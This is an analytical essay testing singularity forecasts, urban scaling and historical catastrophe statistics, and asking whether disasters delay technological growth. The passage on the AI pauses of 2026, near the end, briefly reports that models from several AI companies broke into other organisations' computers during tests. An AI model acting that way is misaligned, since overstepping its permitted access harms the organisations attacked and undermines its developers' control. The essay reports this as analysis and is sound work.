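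A bigger problem is that the singularity date moves as newer data come in. Johansen and Sornette's own results show this when arranged by the last year of data:

| Last year of data | Singularity date | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Over 29 years, the predicted singularity came only two years closer. Roodman's fits to world output showed the same pattern. Johansen and Sornette set the 1970 result aside as a discrepancy and based their ten-year margin on the spread of the other dates. That margin therefore measures how much the fits differ from one another but does not account for their steady drift toward later dates.

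### What has happened since 2001

Without its wave, the best fit gives a world population of about 12 billion in 2022. The wave could change this by only about 8%, so the fit would still exceed the actual population of 8 billion.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed. They compare this to a coin spinning on a table, which speeds up as if towards a singularity until friction abruptly stops it. They interpret the slowdown after 1970 as a sign that humanity was entering the change of regime they expected around 2052, and add that the 80 years between the two dates are only 4% of the period they studied. This percentage is misleading, because nearly all of a hyperbola's growth occurs in the last few percent of its time. Their interpretation is also hard to refute, since continued acceleration would have supported the singularity and they count a slowdown as the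 start of the new regime.

Their forecast for the Dow was easier to check. They fitted it with a longer formula with nine adjustable parameters and rejected most of the solutions because the parameter values looked unreasonable. Five solutions remained, with singularity dates of 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067. The first two fit noticeably worse than the other three, whose errors differ by less than 0.3%.

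The preferred solution, 2053, predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index ended 2020 a little above 30,000 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. It ended 2025 below 50,000, so it would have had to more than double in 2026 to reach 100,000. Share prices rose a great deal, but they didn't accelerate as the formula predicted.

Johansen and Sornette also report log-periodic waves in shorter stock market bubbles, including those before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, before the fall of the Nasdaq in April 2000, and in 21 bubbles in Latin American and Asian markets. All of these bubbles ended in a crash or a severe fall. To know whether the wave gives useful warning, we would also need to know how often it appears when no crash follows, and how accurate forecasts are when published beforehand. The Dow forecast was published beforehand.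 Its singularity date is still to come, but prices have so far been well below the forecast.

### Crises or a change of regime?

Johansen and Sornette describe several possible futures around 2052. In the worst, a damaged planet causes a severe recession, terrorism spreads, and rich communities shut themselves behind fortifications. In another, people move smoothly to an economy that values knowledge more than material wealth. In a third, they settle other planets, and growth accelerates again towards a new singularity centuries later. Only the first resembles a catastrophe, and the equation can't be used to choose between them.

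The paper also describes a study in which Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou applied the method directly to crises. They took 14 dates of economic crisis in Western history, from 6500 BCE to 1975, and found that the dates converged on 2080 ± 30 with a ratio of 1.32. If the series continued, further crises would come around 2000, 2020, 2034 and 2045.

This is closer to the claim that crises cluster before a singularity, but the list has the same weakness as lists of milestones. It includes only two crises before 1000 BCE and four after 1800, perhaps because historians know more about recent ones. At a ratio of 1.32, there should be about 16 steps between the first date and the last, but the list has only 13. Either some crises are missing or the series is less regular than the ratio implies. Some crisis was likely near 2000 and 2020 anyway, so matching those dates would be weak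 evidence.

### Cities that have to keep innovating

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, give a more concrete reason for repeated crises. The group, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, compared cities of different sizes and fitted this relationship to many kinds of data:

Y = Y₀·N^(1+B)

N is a city's population, Y is something the city produces or uses, and Y₀ is a constant. The exponent, 1 + B, is above 1 if larger cities have more of Y per person. The last column of the table shows how much more or less of Y there is per person in a city with twice the population.

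| Measure | Exponent (95% confidence interval) | Difference per person |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | 21% more |
| Economic output, EU | 1.26 (1.09–1.46) | 20% more |
| New AIDS cases, US | 1.23 (1.18–1.29) | 17% more |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | 12% more |
| Economic output, China | 1.15 (1.06–1.23) | 11% more |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | 9% more |
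| Housing, US | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | the same |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | 15% fewer |

Bettencourt and colleagues put the higher exponents down to social contact. People in larger cities meet more people, which helps both ideas and diseases to spread. They then suppose that a city spends everything it produces on supporting its people and adding new ones. If R is the amount needed to support one person for a year and E is the amount needed to add one, then:

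dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^(1+B) − (R/E)·N

The first term is the growth equation, and the second subtracts the resources needed to support the population. When B is above zero and a city produces more than it needs, its population approaches infinity as a definite date nears.

The equation alone doesn't produce a collapse. A city shrinks when it produces less per person than each person needs, but in this model output per person rises as the city grows, so growth moves the city further from shrinking. To get a collapse, Bettencourt and colleagues assume that the city runs short of resources. Any city whose population heads for infinity must eventually run short, but the model doesn't determine when the shortage would start or how many people it would harm.

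A major innovation can prevent the collapse by changing the constants, which starts a new cycle with a later singularity. The time available in each cycle is proportional to 1/N^B, so larger cities must innovate sooner. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a city of a million people has about 50 years. By the same formula, a city of ten million would have about 40. They omit the ratio of R to Y₀, which means assuming that a settlement of one person would produce exactly what that person needs.

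The time between innovations shortens very slowly as the population grows. It halves only after the population has grown about 100-fold if B is 0.15, or more than 2,000-fold if B is 0.09.

The historical evidence comes from New York City. Its growth rate shows periods of acceleration separated by brief slowdowns, and the rate at which these periods get shorter fits a B of 0.09. The crises in this record are the slowdowns, and the city did not collapse during them.

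### The dispute over the exponents

Later research confirms that many large cities produce more per person. *Urban Scaling of Cities in the Netherlands* (2015) reports an exponent for output of 1.15 for the 22 larger central cities within their official boundaries and 1.13 for the wider urban areas, with confidence intervals above 1 in both cases. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) also finds exponents above 1 for incomes in Australia and output in Brazil.

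City boundaries matter much more in some other countries. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) describes a study in which the evidence for any exponent other than 1 "virtually vanishes" when researchers try different boundaries. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an example in which small cities look greener than large ones under one definition of a city and less green under another. The statistical method can also change the result.

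Even a reliable exponent might not show that size makes cities productive, because productive cities attract people and a good harbour could make a city both large and rich. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) criticizes the usual estimates for not addressing either possibility.

The singularity also depends on exactly how output per person rises with population. According to *Urban characteristics attributable to density-driven tie formation* (2012), Cosma Shalizi re-examined the data and suggested that output per person may rise with the logarithm of population instead of a power of it. In *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), Bettencourt and two coauthors show that growth driven by a logarithm is only a double exponential. Larger cities would still grow faster, but they would never reach a singularity.

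Another difficulty is that the exponents compare different cities in the same year, while the growth equation describes one city over time. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) makes this objection. Costs also change as a city grows. Bettencourt and colleagues found that housing costs rise with city size about as much as wealth does. If the costs of supporting and adding a person both rose in proportion to output per person, N^B would cancel out of the equation and growth would be exponential.

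### From cities to civilisations

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the city equation to whole civilisations. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into one global city, because people no longer have to live near each other to exchange ideas. A civilisation like this would need major innovations at ever shorter intervals. If it could not produce the next one in time, it would collapse or fall back to a less active state. They call this "asymptotic burnout".

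They suggest this explains why we see no alien civilisations. Some burn out, and the others notice the danger and give up unlimited growth, so neither kind spreads across the galaxy. They mention small examples of people changing course: the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the reduction in nuclear weapons after the Cold War and the moratorium on whaling.

Wong and Bartlett claim that a civilisation must end by a definite date if the exponent is above 2, because the intervals between innovations then have a finite sum. They say a civilisation that meets every deadline can last forever if the exponent is below 2, since the intervals then add up to infinity.

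This result holds only if the population rises by about the same number of people in each cycle. If it rises by the same percentage instead, the intervals have a finite sum for any exponent above 1. For example, with an exponent of 1.2 and a population that doubles in each cycle, each interval is 13% shorter than the last. If the first interval lasts 50 years, they total less than 400 years. If the population stops growing, the intervals stop shrinking and the deadline never becomes impossible to meet.

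World population growth slowed as the internet connected more people, the opposite of what the equation predicts for a global city. The UN expects the population to peak only about a quarter above its present size. Wong and Bartlett's equation describes population growth, so they would need a different one to argue that energy use or computing matters more than the number of people.

They acknowledge that their hypothesis has no evidence yet. They propose measuring whether the world's exponents changed as printing, radio and the internet spread. This could show whether a global city exists, but the burnout claim would also need evidence that societies collapse after missing an innovation. The lost cities they list don't provide that evidence, because a volcano buried Pompeii and a nuclear accident emptied Pripyat. They also note that few modern cities have disappeared completely, and that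 even Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered after the atomic bombs destroyed them.

Burnout would be a catastrophe if it stopped technological progress for years. But Wong and Bartlett don't specify how severe it would be, and they expect that in most cases people would survive it and perhaps build cities again.

### Technology and restraint

In *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle*, Nazaretyan blames crises on technology that outgrows people's ability to control themselves. He sees each of Alexander Panov's milestones as the way out of a crisis. When hunting or farming began to fail, for example, people found a new way to live that supported more of them. Their needs and ambitions then grew until the next crisis.

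Panov's model predicts that crises will cluster before the singularity, because the gaps between its transitions get shorter. However, a crisis that ends in a transition speeds up progress, and crises interrupt progress only in societies that fail to find a way out.

Nazaretyan calls his hypothesis the "techno-humanitarian balance" and writes it as an equation:

internal stability = f₁(R)/f₂(T)

R is the quality of a society's restraint, including its morals and its ways of controlling aggression. T is the power of its technology. New weapons or tools raise T at once, while R takes time to catch up. Early success can also reduce restraint, as people feel all-powerful and look forward to "small victorious wars". The same technology protects a society from droughts and outside enemies, so Nazaretyan expects a growing share of crises to be self-inflicted.

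The equation restates the hypothesis in symbols and doesn't add a prediction. Nazaretyan doesn't specify f₁ or f₂ or give units for restraint, so nobody can use it to calculate when a society will become unstable. He takes the shrinking gaps between crises from Panov's list, which may be biased towards recent events.

He also argues that asteroids, volcanoes and changes in climate can't explain the great crises of the past, because the spacing is regular and such causes would not follow a schedule. But even if an asteroid caused one of the extinctions, a compiler could choose milestones that make the dates look regular.

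His main evidence is the "Bloodshed Ratio", the number of killings in a period divided by the population. He reports that it has fallen over the millennia, although weapons have become far deadlier and people live closer together. We would expect this if restraint had grown along with technology, but also if governments became better at policing, or if people became richer and had more to lose from fighting. The ratio measures violence, so it can't also be an independent measure of the restraint that is supposed to prevent violence.

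A proper test would need a measure of restraint that doesn't depend on whether the society later collapsed. Otherwise, researchers could infer a society's restraint from whether it survived, and the hypothesis could never fail. They could score restraint by laws on killing, the treatment of prisoners and limits on leaders' power, without knowing which societies later collapsed. They could score technology by the range and deadliness of weapons and by how much land people could clear. The hypothesis predicts that societies with powerful technology and weak restraint will collapse more often than others, even after allowing for drought and invasion.

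Societies that suddenly obtained weapons from outside would be especially useful for testing Nazaretyan's hypothesis, because their technology changed before their customs could. If he is right, internal violence should have risen soon after the weapons arrived, and then fallen in the societies that developed new restraints. If violence rose just as often in similar societies that received no weapons, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

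A good record in past crises would not let us estimate the odds in the next one, because people can only look back on a history in which every earlier crisis ended well enough for them to exist. Nazaretyan points out that global evolution could have stalled or reversed at each turning point, and that we are here because it didn't.

Nazaretyan describes three possible outcomes for the middle of this century. Civilisation could break down, eventually leaving the Earth lifeless, it could level off for a time, or it could become more complex and spread into space. The first would be a catastrophe, but the hypothesis gives no probability for it. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the century at 50%. Nazaretyan agreed at the time, but by 2015 he thought that figure too optimistic, because political leaders seemed less able to think ahead and wars were becoming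 popular again.

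## Have catastrophes become more frequent or more deadly?

Wars, epidemics and natural disasters have not become steadily more frequent or more deadly as technology has advanced. The number of armed conflicts reached a record in 2025, and reports of AI accidents have risen, but most of these events are far too small to count as catastrophes.

The historical record contains almost no catastrophes in the full sense. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed a little under 2%. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, list 565 conflicts since the year 1. The deadliest relative to population were China's Three Kingdoms wars, which killed 19%. Researchers therefore have to study smaller disasters and assume that the largest ones follow the same pattern.

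### Why a quiet century proves little

The sizes of wars and epidemics have a heavy tail. Enormous events are rare, but much less rare than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do. The usual formula is a power law:

Pr(size > x) ∝ x^(−a)

The smaller a is, the more common huge events are. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates that a is about 0.53 for wars between states that caused more than about 7,000 battle deaths. At that value, a war ten times as deadly is about 30% as common, and all the other wars in a long series together kill, on average, only about 1.1 times as many people as the largest one. A century's death toll from war therefore depends mainly on whether it includes a giant war, and a century without one may have been just as dangerous as the century before.

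Past average death tolls also tend to understate the danger of war, because the worst possible war probably hasn't happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the true average by extending the heavy tail of the distribution of war deaths up to the world's population. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, their estimate was 37 million deaths, about twice the recorded average.

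### Wars between states since 1823

Clauset looked for a trend in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the first period) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

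To see whether chance could explain this pattern, Clauset simulated histories that kept the starting year of every war but drew its size at random from the sizes of all 95. About 11% of the simulated histories contained a stretch as violent as 1914–1939, and 62% contained one at least as peaceful as the years after 1940. He concluded that the long peace could easily be luck. It would have to last about 100 years beyond 2003 to be good evidence that large wars had become less likely.

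The same figures are much better at ruling out a steep rise. By Angus Maddison's estimates, world output grew about 60-fold over this period, and about five-sixths of the period's total output came after 1940. If the chance of a large war had been proportional to output, about 20 of the 24 large wars should have started after 1940, but only five did. The expected number would be about 15 if the chance had been proportional to the square root of output, and eight or nine if it had been constant.

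If we use output to measure technology, the exponent m, which links danger to technology, seems to be well below 0.5 for large wars. With Roodman's B for world output, m would have to be at least 0.55 to make a catastrophe certain before t*.

The danger depends on severity as well as frequency. Nuclear weapons may have made large wars rarer by deterring governments, while making the worst possible war far deadlier. Five large wars in 64 years are too few to show whether this has happened.

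Some researchers have found changes in the sizes of wars. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method that doesn't fix the number or dates of the changes in advance, and found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also chose 1950 as the most likely turning point, after which wars became less deadly. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess for the date, but that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. These results conflict with Clauset's view that there may have been no change, but they don't support a continuing rise either. 1910 and 1950 fall on either side of the World Wars, as we would expect if violence surged and then subsided.

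The case for a decline also depends on how researchers measure deaths. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) finds weak evidence of a decline in raw death tolls and stronger evidence after dividing them by world population. Clauset objects that, because population has grown so much, dividing by it makes almost any steady series of wars look like a decline. Deaths per head are still the better measure of how close a war came to killing a large share of humanity.

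### Two thousand years of conflict, and 2025

Missing records become a serious problem over longer periods. Of the 565 conflicts that Cirillo and Taleb list, 504 took place after 1500, which would make conflicts about 24 times as frequent as before. They attribute the apparent rise to reporting bias, because historians know far less about ancient and early medieval wars. They also note that the death toll of 13 million for China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century could be ten times too high. Part of the recorded population loss may have come from a shortage of tax collectors to count the survivors.

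Cirillo and Taleb therefore looked for a trend only in the years since 1500. They found that conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths occurred at a roughly constant rate. They used hundreds of conflicts in this test, so they should have detected any large and lasting rise in frequency.

Much bigger conflicts are too rare for such a test. Over the whole 2,000 years, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. At a constant rate, a gap of 60 years or more would have about a 50% chance.

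These gaps were also more uneven than a constant rate would produce. They differed from their mean length by 114 years on average, compared with about 68 under a constant rate. Adjusting the death tolls for population growth doesn't remove the unevenness. The largest conflicts therefore seem to have clustered. But early conflicts missing from the record would leave long gaps, and one war can lead to another, as the First World War did to the Second. Clustering before a singularity would require the gaps to keep getting shorter towards the present.

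Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, offer some evidence of contagion. They measured 2,369 gaps between successive military disputes between the same two states from 1816 to 2014. Gaps of about 250 days to 55 years followed a power law, so some pairs of states clashed again quickly while others stayed at peace for decades. Earlier studies that put all conflicts into one series had not found this pattern. The pattern is consistent with each conflict helping to cause the next, but a mixture of pairs that clash often and pairs that rarely do would also produce it.

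The latest figures do show a rise in organised violence. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. All organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from about 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

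The 2025 death toll was about 3 per 100,000 people, compared with roughly 500 per 100,000 each year during the Second World War. Counting conflicts can also overstate the number of separate crises. The German broadcaster DW points out that Israel's fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon, Iran and Yemen counts as different conflicts. The death toll again depended heavily on a few events. PRIO's *Conflict trends* reports that deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500 in a year, and attributes the increase to Sudan. Conflict has clearly increased since 2023, but two years can't establish a long-term trend.

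### Epidemics since 1600

Extreme epidemics are as rare as giant wars, but smaller outbreaks are common enough to show whether the underlying rate is changing. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used these smaller outbreaks to estimate how the chance of an extreme epidemic has changed. They measured the intensity of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, defined as the share of the world's population each one killed per year. They assumed that intensities always follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, with *a* fixed at 0.71, and let the number of epidemics per year vary as it did in the record. The chance of an extreme epidemic therefore rises with the number of outbreaks.

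The table shows their estimates for an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.7 people per thousand each year.

| Period or scenario | Chance per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest since 1600 | 0.11% to 0.89% | about 880 to 110 years |
| Around 1918 | 0.55% | 181 years |
| At the rate of outbreaks in 2000–2019 | 0.11% | about 880 years |
| If new diseases emerged three times as often | 0.34% | 292 years |

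These estimates include the changes made after the *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The paper originally gave a present-day wait of 400 years. The chance of an extreme epidemic is now at the bottom of its range for the last four centuries, and has fallen to about a fifth of what it was around 1918 while technology advanced greatly.

Marani and colleagues expect the chance of an extreme epidemic to rise as much as threefold in the coming decades. They cite research showing that new diseases emerged more and more often between 1940 and 2000, partly because environmental change brings people into contact with diseases carried by animals. Better detection probably explains some of that increase. Even if the chance tripled, it would still be lower than it was around 1918.

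The record would have revealed a lasting rise in natural epidemics if there had been one, since the method detected a ninefold variation in the yearly number of outbreaks. It is much weaker evidence about engineered epidemics, which Shovelain and Turchin worry about most. The intensities come entirely from epidemics before 1945, when nobody could engineer a virus, and engineered viruses might spread or kill in ways that don't fit the old distribution. The distribution also leaves out the effect of modern vaccines and treatments, which should make natural epidemics less deadly.

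Researchers also disagree about how heavy the tail is. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 2,500 years of pandemics and found a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if the world's population didn't limit it. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that distributions without such a heavy tail could fit equally well. The two views imply very different chances of a pandemic far worse than any on record, and a few dozen historical pandemics aren't enough to show which is right.

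### Natural disasters as a check on reporting

Natural disasters make a useful comparison because technology has little influence on how often many of them happen. Earthquakes are the clearest case. Disaster databases list many more deadly earthquakes in recent decades than in the early twentieth century, although the Earth's crust hasn't become more active. Better reporting and larger populations in earthquake zones account for the increase. Other disaster counts that rely on news and government reports could rise for the same reasons.

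In the World Meteorological Organization's 2021 atlas of weather, climate and water disasters, the number of recorded disasters increased fivefold over 50 years, partly because reporting improved and partly because climate change made some extreme weather more common. Yet deaths fell from more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s to fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s. World population nearly doubled in that time, so deaths per head fell roughly fivefold. Early warnings and stronger buildings saved many lives, which fits the argument that richer societies buy more safety.

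Disaster deaths are heavy-tailed, so a single event can also distort the decline in deaths. The Bhola cyclone of 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, roughly half of the decade's total. Without it, annual deaths would have fallen only slightly, although deaths per head would still have roughly halved. Overall, reported natural disasters have increased while deaths per head have fallen. These records could show clustering if it occurred, but they can't be used to test whether new technology causes it.

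### Nuclear near misses and AI incidents

Technological accidents are the most relevant to the claim but the most poorly recorded. In its 2014 report *Too Close for Comfort*, the think tank Chatham House listed 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. Four happened around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, two in the 1970s, three in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one in the 2000s. The 1962 cases are a cluster, but a political crisis caused it, and cases didn't become more frequent as more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

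Reporting bias works in the opposite direction for near misses, because governments keep them secret and recent ones are more likely to be missing from the list. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and the public didn't learn of it until the 1990s. The list shows no reliable rise or fall, and it could easily omit a recent cluster.

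Reports of AI accidents have increased. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, so incidents per user may have fallen. The database also relies heavily on news reports, and journalists became more interested in AI. A fake video and a fatal car crash each count as one incident, so a rising total doesn't show that accidents are becoming more severe.

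A better test would count only incidents above a fixed level of harm and compare their number with how much people use AI. It would need many years of data, because the harm AI causes may also have a heavy tail. The existing database could show a surge in minor incidents, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so every surviving civilisation will find none in its past, however dangerous that past was. This selection effect can also hide a rise in accidents that could cause extinction. Suppose such accidents become ten times as frequent, but nine out of ten now kill everybody. On average, the survivors will have seen as many accidents as before, so they might wrongly conclude that the danger has not risen.

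People disagree about how much they can learn from their own survival. Some argue that survival is no evidence about past danger, since nobody could have observed anything else. Others argue that it is some evidence of safety, because safe worlds contain more survivors than dangerous ones.

The selection effect is small for disasters that kill only a few percent of humanity. Nearly everyone survived the Second World War and the 1918 influenza, so selection can't explain why large wars and natural epidemics have not become more frequent. Selection matters most for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, if the worst cases would leave no survivors.

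## Would a catastrophe stop technological growth or delay it?

A catastrophe that left survivors would probably delay technological growth rather than end it. Past disasters usually delayed growth by less than the growth equation implies, because people kept most of their knowledge. Growth would stop permanently only if survivors lost something they needed and couldn't replace. In 2026, AI companies slowed some of their own work after accidents far smaller than a catastrophe, but only for weeks.

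### How much time a loss costs

Rearranging the solution of the growth equation gives the time left before the singularity date:

t* − t = 1/(aB·y^B)

If a catastrophe destroys a fraction f of y, the level falls to (1 − f)·y, and the time left changes to:

new time left = old time left × (1 − f)^(−B)

Suppose that half of y disappears 20 years before the singularity. The time left rises to 40 years if B is 1, or to 29 years if B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output. Growth in the equation depends only on the present level of y, so the delay is the time y originally took to grow from the lower level to the higher one.

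The table shows the delay for different losses with 20 years left.

| Share lost | Delay if B = 1 | Delay if B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 9 years |
| 90% | 180 years | 51 years |
| 99% | 1,980 years | 232 years |

The delay is proportional to the time left before the singularity. If B is 1 and 1,000 years remain, losing half delays the singularity by another 1,000 years, compared with 20 years in the table. The same loss causes a shorter delay if it happens later, because growth is faster by then. If catastrophes do cluster just before a singularity, they will happen when each one causes the least delay.

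Only a long series of disasters could keep the singularity from arriving. If B is 1, a hyperbolically growing quantity doubles as the time left falls from 20 years to ten, and halving it puts the singularity 20 years away again. To keep returning it to that distance, disasters would have to halve the quantity every ten years or cut it by 10% every two years. If B is 0.55, the quantity grows faster 20 years before the singularity, so the halvings would have to come about every six years.

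### What past disasters cost

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people around 1350. Plague kept returning, and England didn't regain its earlier population until about the seventeenth century. But each survivor had more land and tools, and English labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century. Invention continued, and Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press around 1450, when Europe still had fewer people than before the plague.

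If the plague killed a tenth of the world's population, the equation implies a delay of about 75 years, with B set to 1 and von Foerster's date for the singularity. That delay is plausible for population, since most estimates of the world's population in 1400 are no higher than those for 1300.

Later disasters were smaller relative to the world. Population growth at the time could offset the deaths from the 1918 influenza in about three years. The economist Robert Barro and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the epidemic lowered output per person by about 6% in a typical country.

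American output was a poor guide to invention during the Great Depression. Output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but it passed its 1929 level in 1936. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States. Companies bought less machinery, yet the number of researchers in American manufacturing more than doubled between 1933 and 1940.

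The equation fails most clearly for Germany after the Second World War. By Maddison's estimates, German output fell by about two-thirds between 1944 and 1946, to a level first reached in the 1890s. Germany had originally taken nearly 50 years to grow from that level to its wartime peak, but after the war it did so in only about ten. The war also brought large government programmes for radar, jet engines, computers and penicillin, but it pulled scientists away from other work, so its overall effect on invention is unclear.

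These recoveries may be too encouraging. Germany could buy machines from countries that the war hadn't damaged, and it received American aid. After a worldwide catastrophe, there might be no undamaged country to help.

### People, machines and knowledge

The equation goes wrong because it measures everything with one number, while a disaster can destroy people, machines and knowledge in different proportions.

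Kremer's model gives a much shorter delay than the one-number equation if a plague halves the population but leaves technology unchanged. With α at two-thirds, income per person rises by 26%, which lets the population grow back. In the meantime, fewer people look for improvements. If the population recovers steadily over 100 years, an average of a quarter of the usual searchers are missing during that century, so technology ends up about 25 years behind. With 1,000 years left before the singularity, the one-number equation would give a delay of 1,000 years, because it treats losing half the people as also losing half of everything they had achieved.

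Destroyed machines can also be replaced faster than they were invented. German engineers already knew how to build a steel mill, so they didn't have to repeat 50 years of research. Knowledge is harder to destroy than machines because it is stored in many books, computers and heads. Losing it would come closest to the equation's assumption that growth must restart from an earlier stage.

For AI, the equation could instead underestimate the delay. Taiwan's factories produce most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A war that destroyed these factories might kill a tiny share of humanity but delay AI for years. Existing chips would still work, so AI research would slow before it stopped.

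### Could a collapse be permanent?

In the growth equation, no loss short of everything is permanent, because the new time left is always finite. But machines wear out and skills disappear unless somebody teaches them. Subtracting a constant upkeep cost, c, allows a permanent collapse:

growth rate = a·y^B − c

If y falls so far that a·y^B is less than c, y starts to shrink, which lowers its growth rate further. Suppose a·y^B is initially 3% a year and upkeep, c, is 1%. If B is 1, losing more than two-thirds of y starts a decline that never reverses. If B is 0.55, the loss has to exceed about 86%.

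These percentages are only illustrative, and early history suggests that the actual threshold is lower. World output in 10,000 BCE was about 1/46,000 of what it is now, and it still grew. A collapse would be permanent only if survivors faced worse conditions than the first farmers did.

Exhausted resources are one reason a catastrophe might stop technological growth rather than delay it. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in 1964 that a species has only one chance at advanced technology on each planet, because it uses up the coal, oil and rich ores that a second attempt would need. Shovelain and Turchin cite Nell Watson's term "W-risks" for catastrophes after which civilisation can't restart for lack of easily accessible resources.

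Survivors might also lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that Tasmania's people gave up bone tools and other complex techniques after rising seas isolated them, because a small population has fewer experts to learn from. Other researchers dispute this reading. In the 2000s, even the United States had to spend years relearning how to make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, because the original staff had left and the records were incomplete.

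Politics could stop growth without any shortage. Shovelain and Turchin want a global control system that would license a limited number of agents to use dangerous technologies and cover all territory, including space colonies. A government with that much power could also hold back technology in general, and it would have no foreign rivals to overtake it. No past government has lasted more than a small fraction of human history, but none has ruled the whole world or had AI to help it watch everyone.

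The philosopher Toby Ord makes a strong case in *The Precipice* (2020) that civilization could recover from a catastrophe. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, so they don't seem to require unusual luck. Survivors would also have advantages over the first farmers, including domesticated crops, metal in the ruins of cities, and books and machines to learn from.

Ord's argument is stronger for farming than for industry, which developed once and then spread before anyone else could invent it independently. Fuel would be a real difficulty, but it would not necessarily prevent a second industrial revolution. A good deal of coal remains, rivers can supply electricity, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. Industrialization might be slower and more expensive the second time.

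In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity. She judged that the survivors would probably avoid extinction even in the worst of these, which would leave about 800,000 people. But survival is only the first requirement for rebuilding industry. Haydn Belfield, in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), also leans towards recovery, based on research into past societies that collapsed.

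If a disaster reduced y by 99.99% 20 years before the singularity, the equation would give a delay of about 3,000 years with B at 0.55, or 200,000 years with B at 1. Mammal species typically last around a million years, so people could have time to recover in either case. Recovery seems more likely than permanent collapse, but the historical examples are all regional, and they are weak evidence about a world with depleted mines or a single government.

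### Does a delay matter in the long run?

Growth in the real world has to end at some physical limit, so a setback changes when the economy reaches that limit but hardly affects what happens afterwards.

Suppose B is 1 and the economy loses 1% of its output 20 years before the singularity. The loss delays the singularity by about ten weeks. A year before the original singularity date, the economy is 17% smaller than it would have been, but the gap disappears once the economy would have reached the limit with or without the loss. Boosting growth has a similarly temporary effect. If civilisation could last for billions of years, whether it survives matters far more than whether it reaches the singularity ten weeks sooner or later.

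The argument doesn't really depend on hyperbolic growth, since any curve that reaches a limit soon enough gives the same result. Hyperbolic growth mainly brings the limit closer. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. He calculated that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If growth could stay exponential for a very long time, even a slightly higher growth rate would eventually make an enormous difference.

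A delay also harms people alive at the time. Those who die in a catastrophe, or from a disease that a richer world would have cured, gain nothing from a later recovery.

### The AI accidents and pauses of 2026

Unlike a catastrophe, a deliberate pause leaves the level of technology where it is, so it delays the singularity by exactly the length of the pause, whatever the value of B. If only part of the work stops, the delay is shorter.

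AI companies delayed their own work on a small scale in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice after accidents of its own, while Anthropic delayed training its latest model and described this as a precaution. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These accidents were serious security failures but nowhere near catastrophes.

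| What stopped or slipped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of models for release, announced in August | two weeks |
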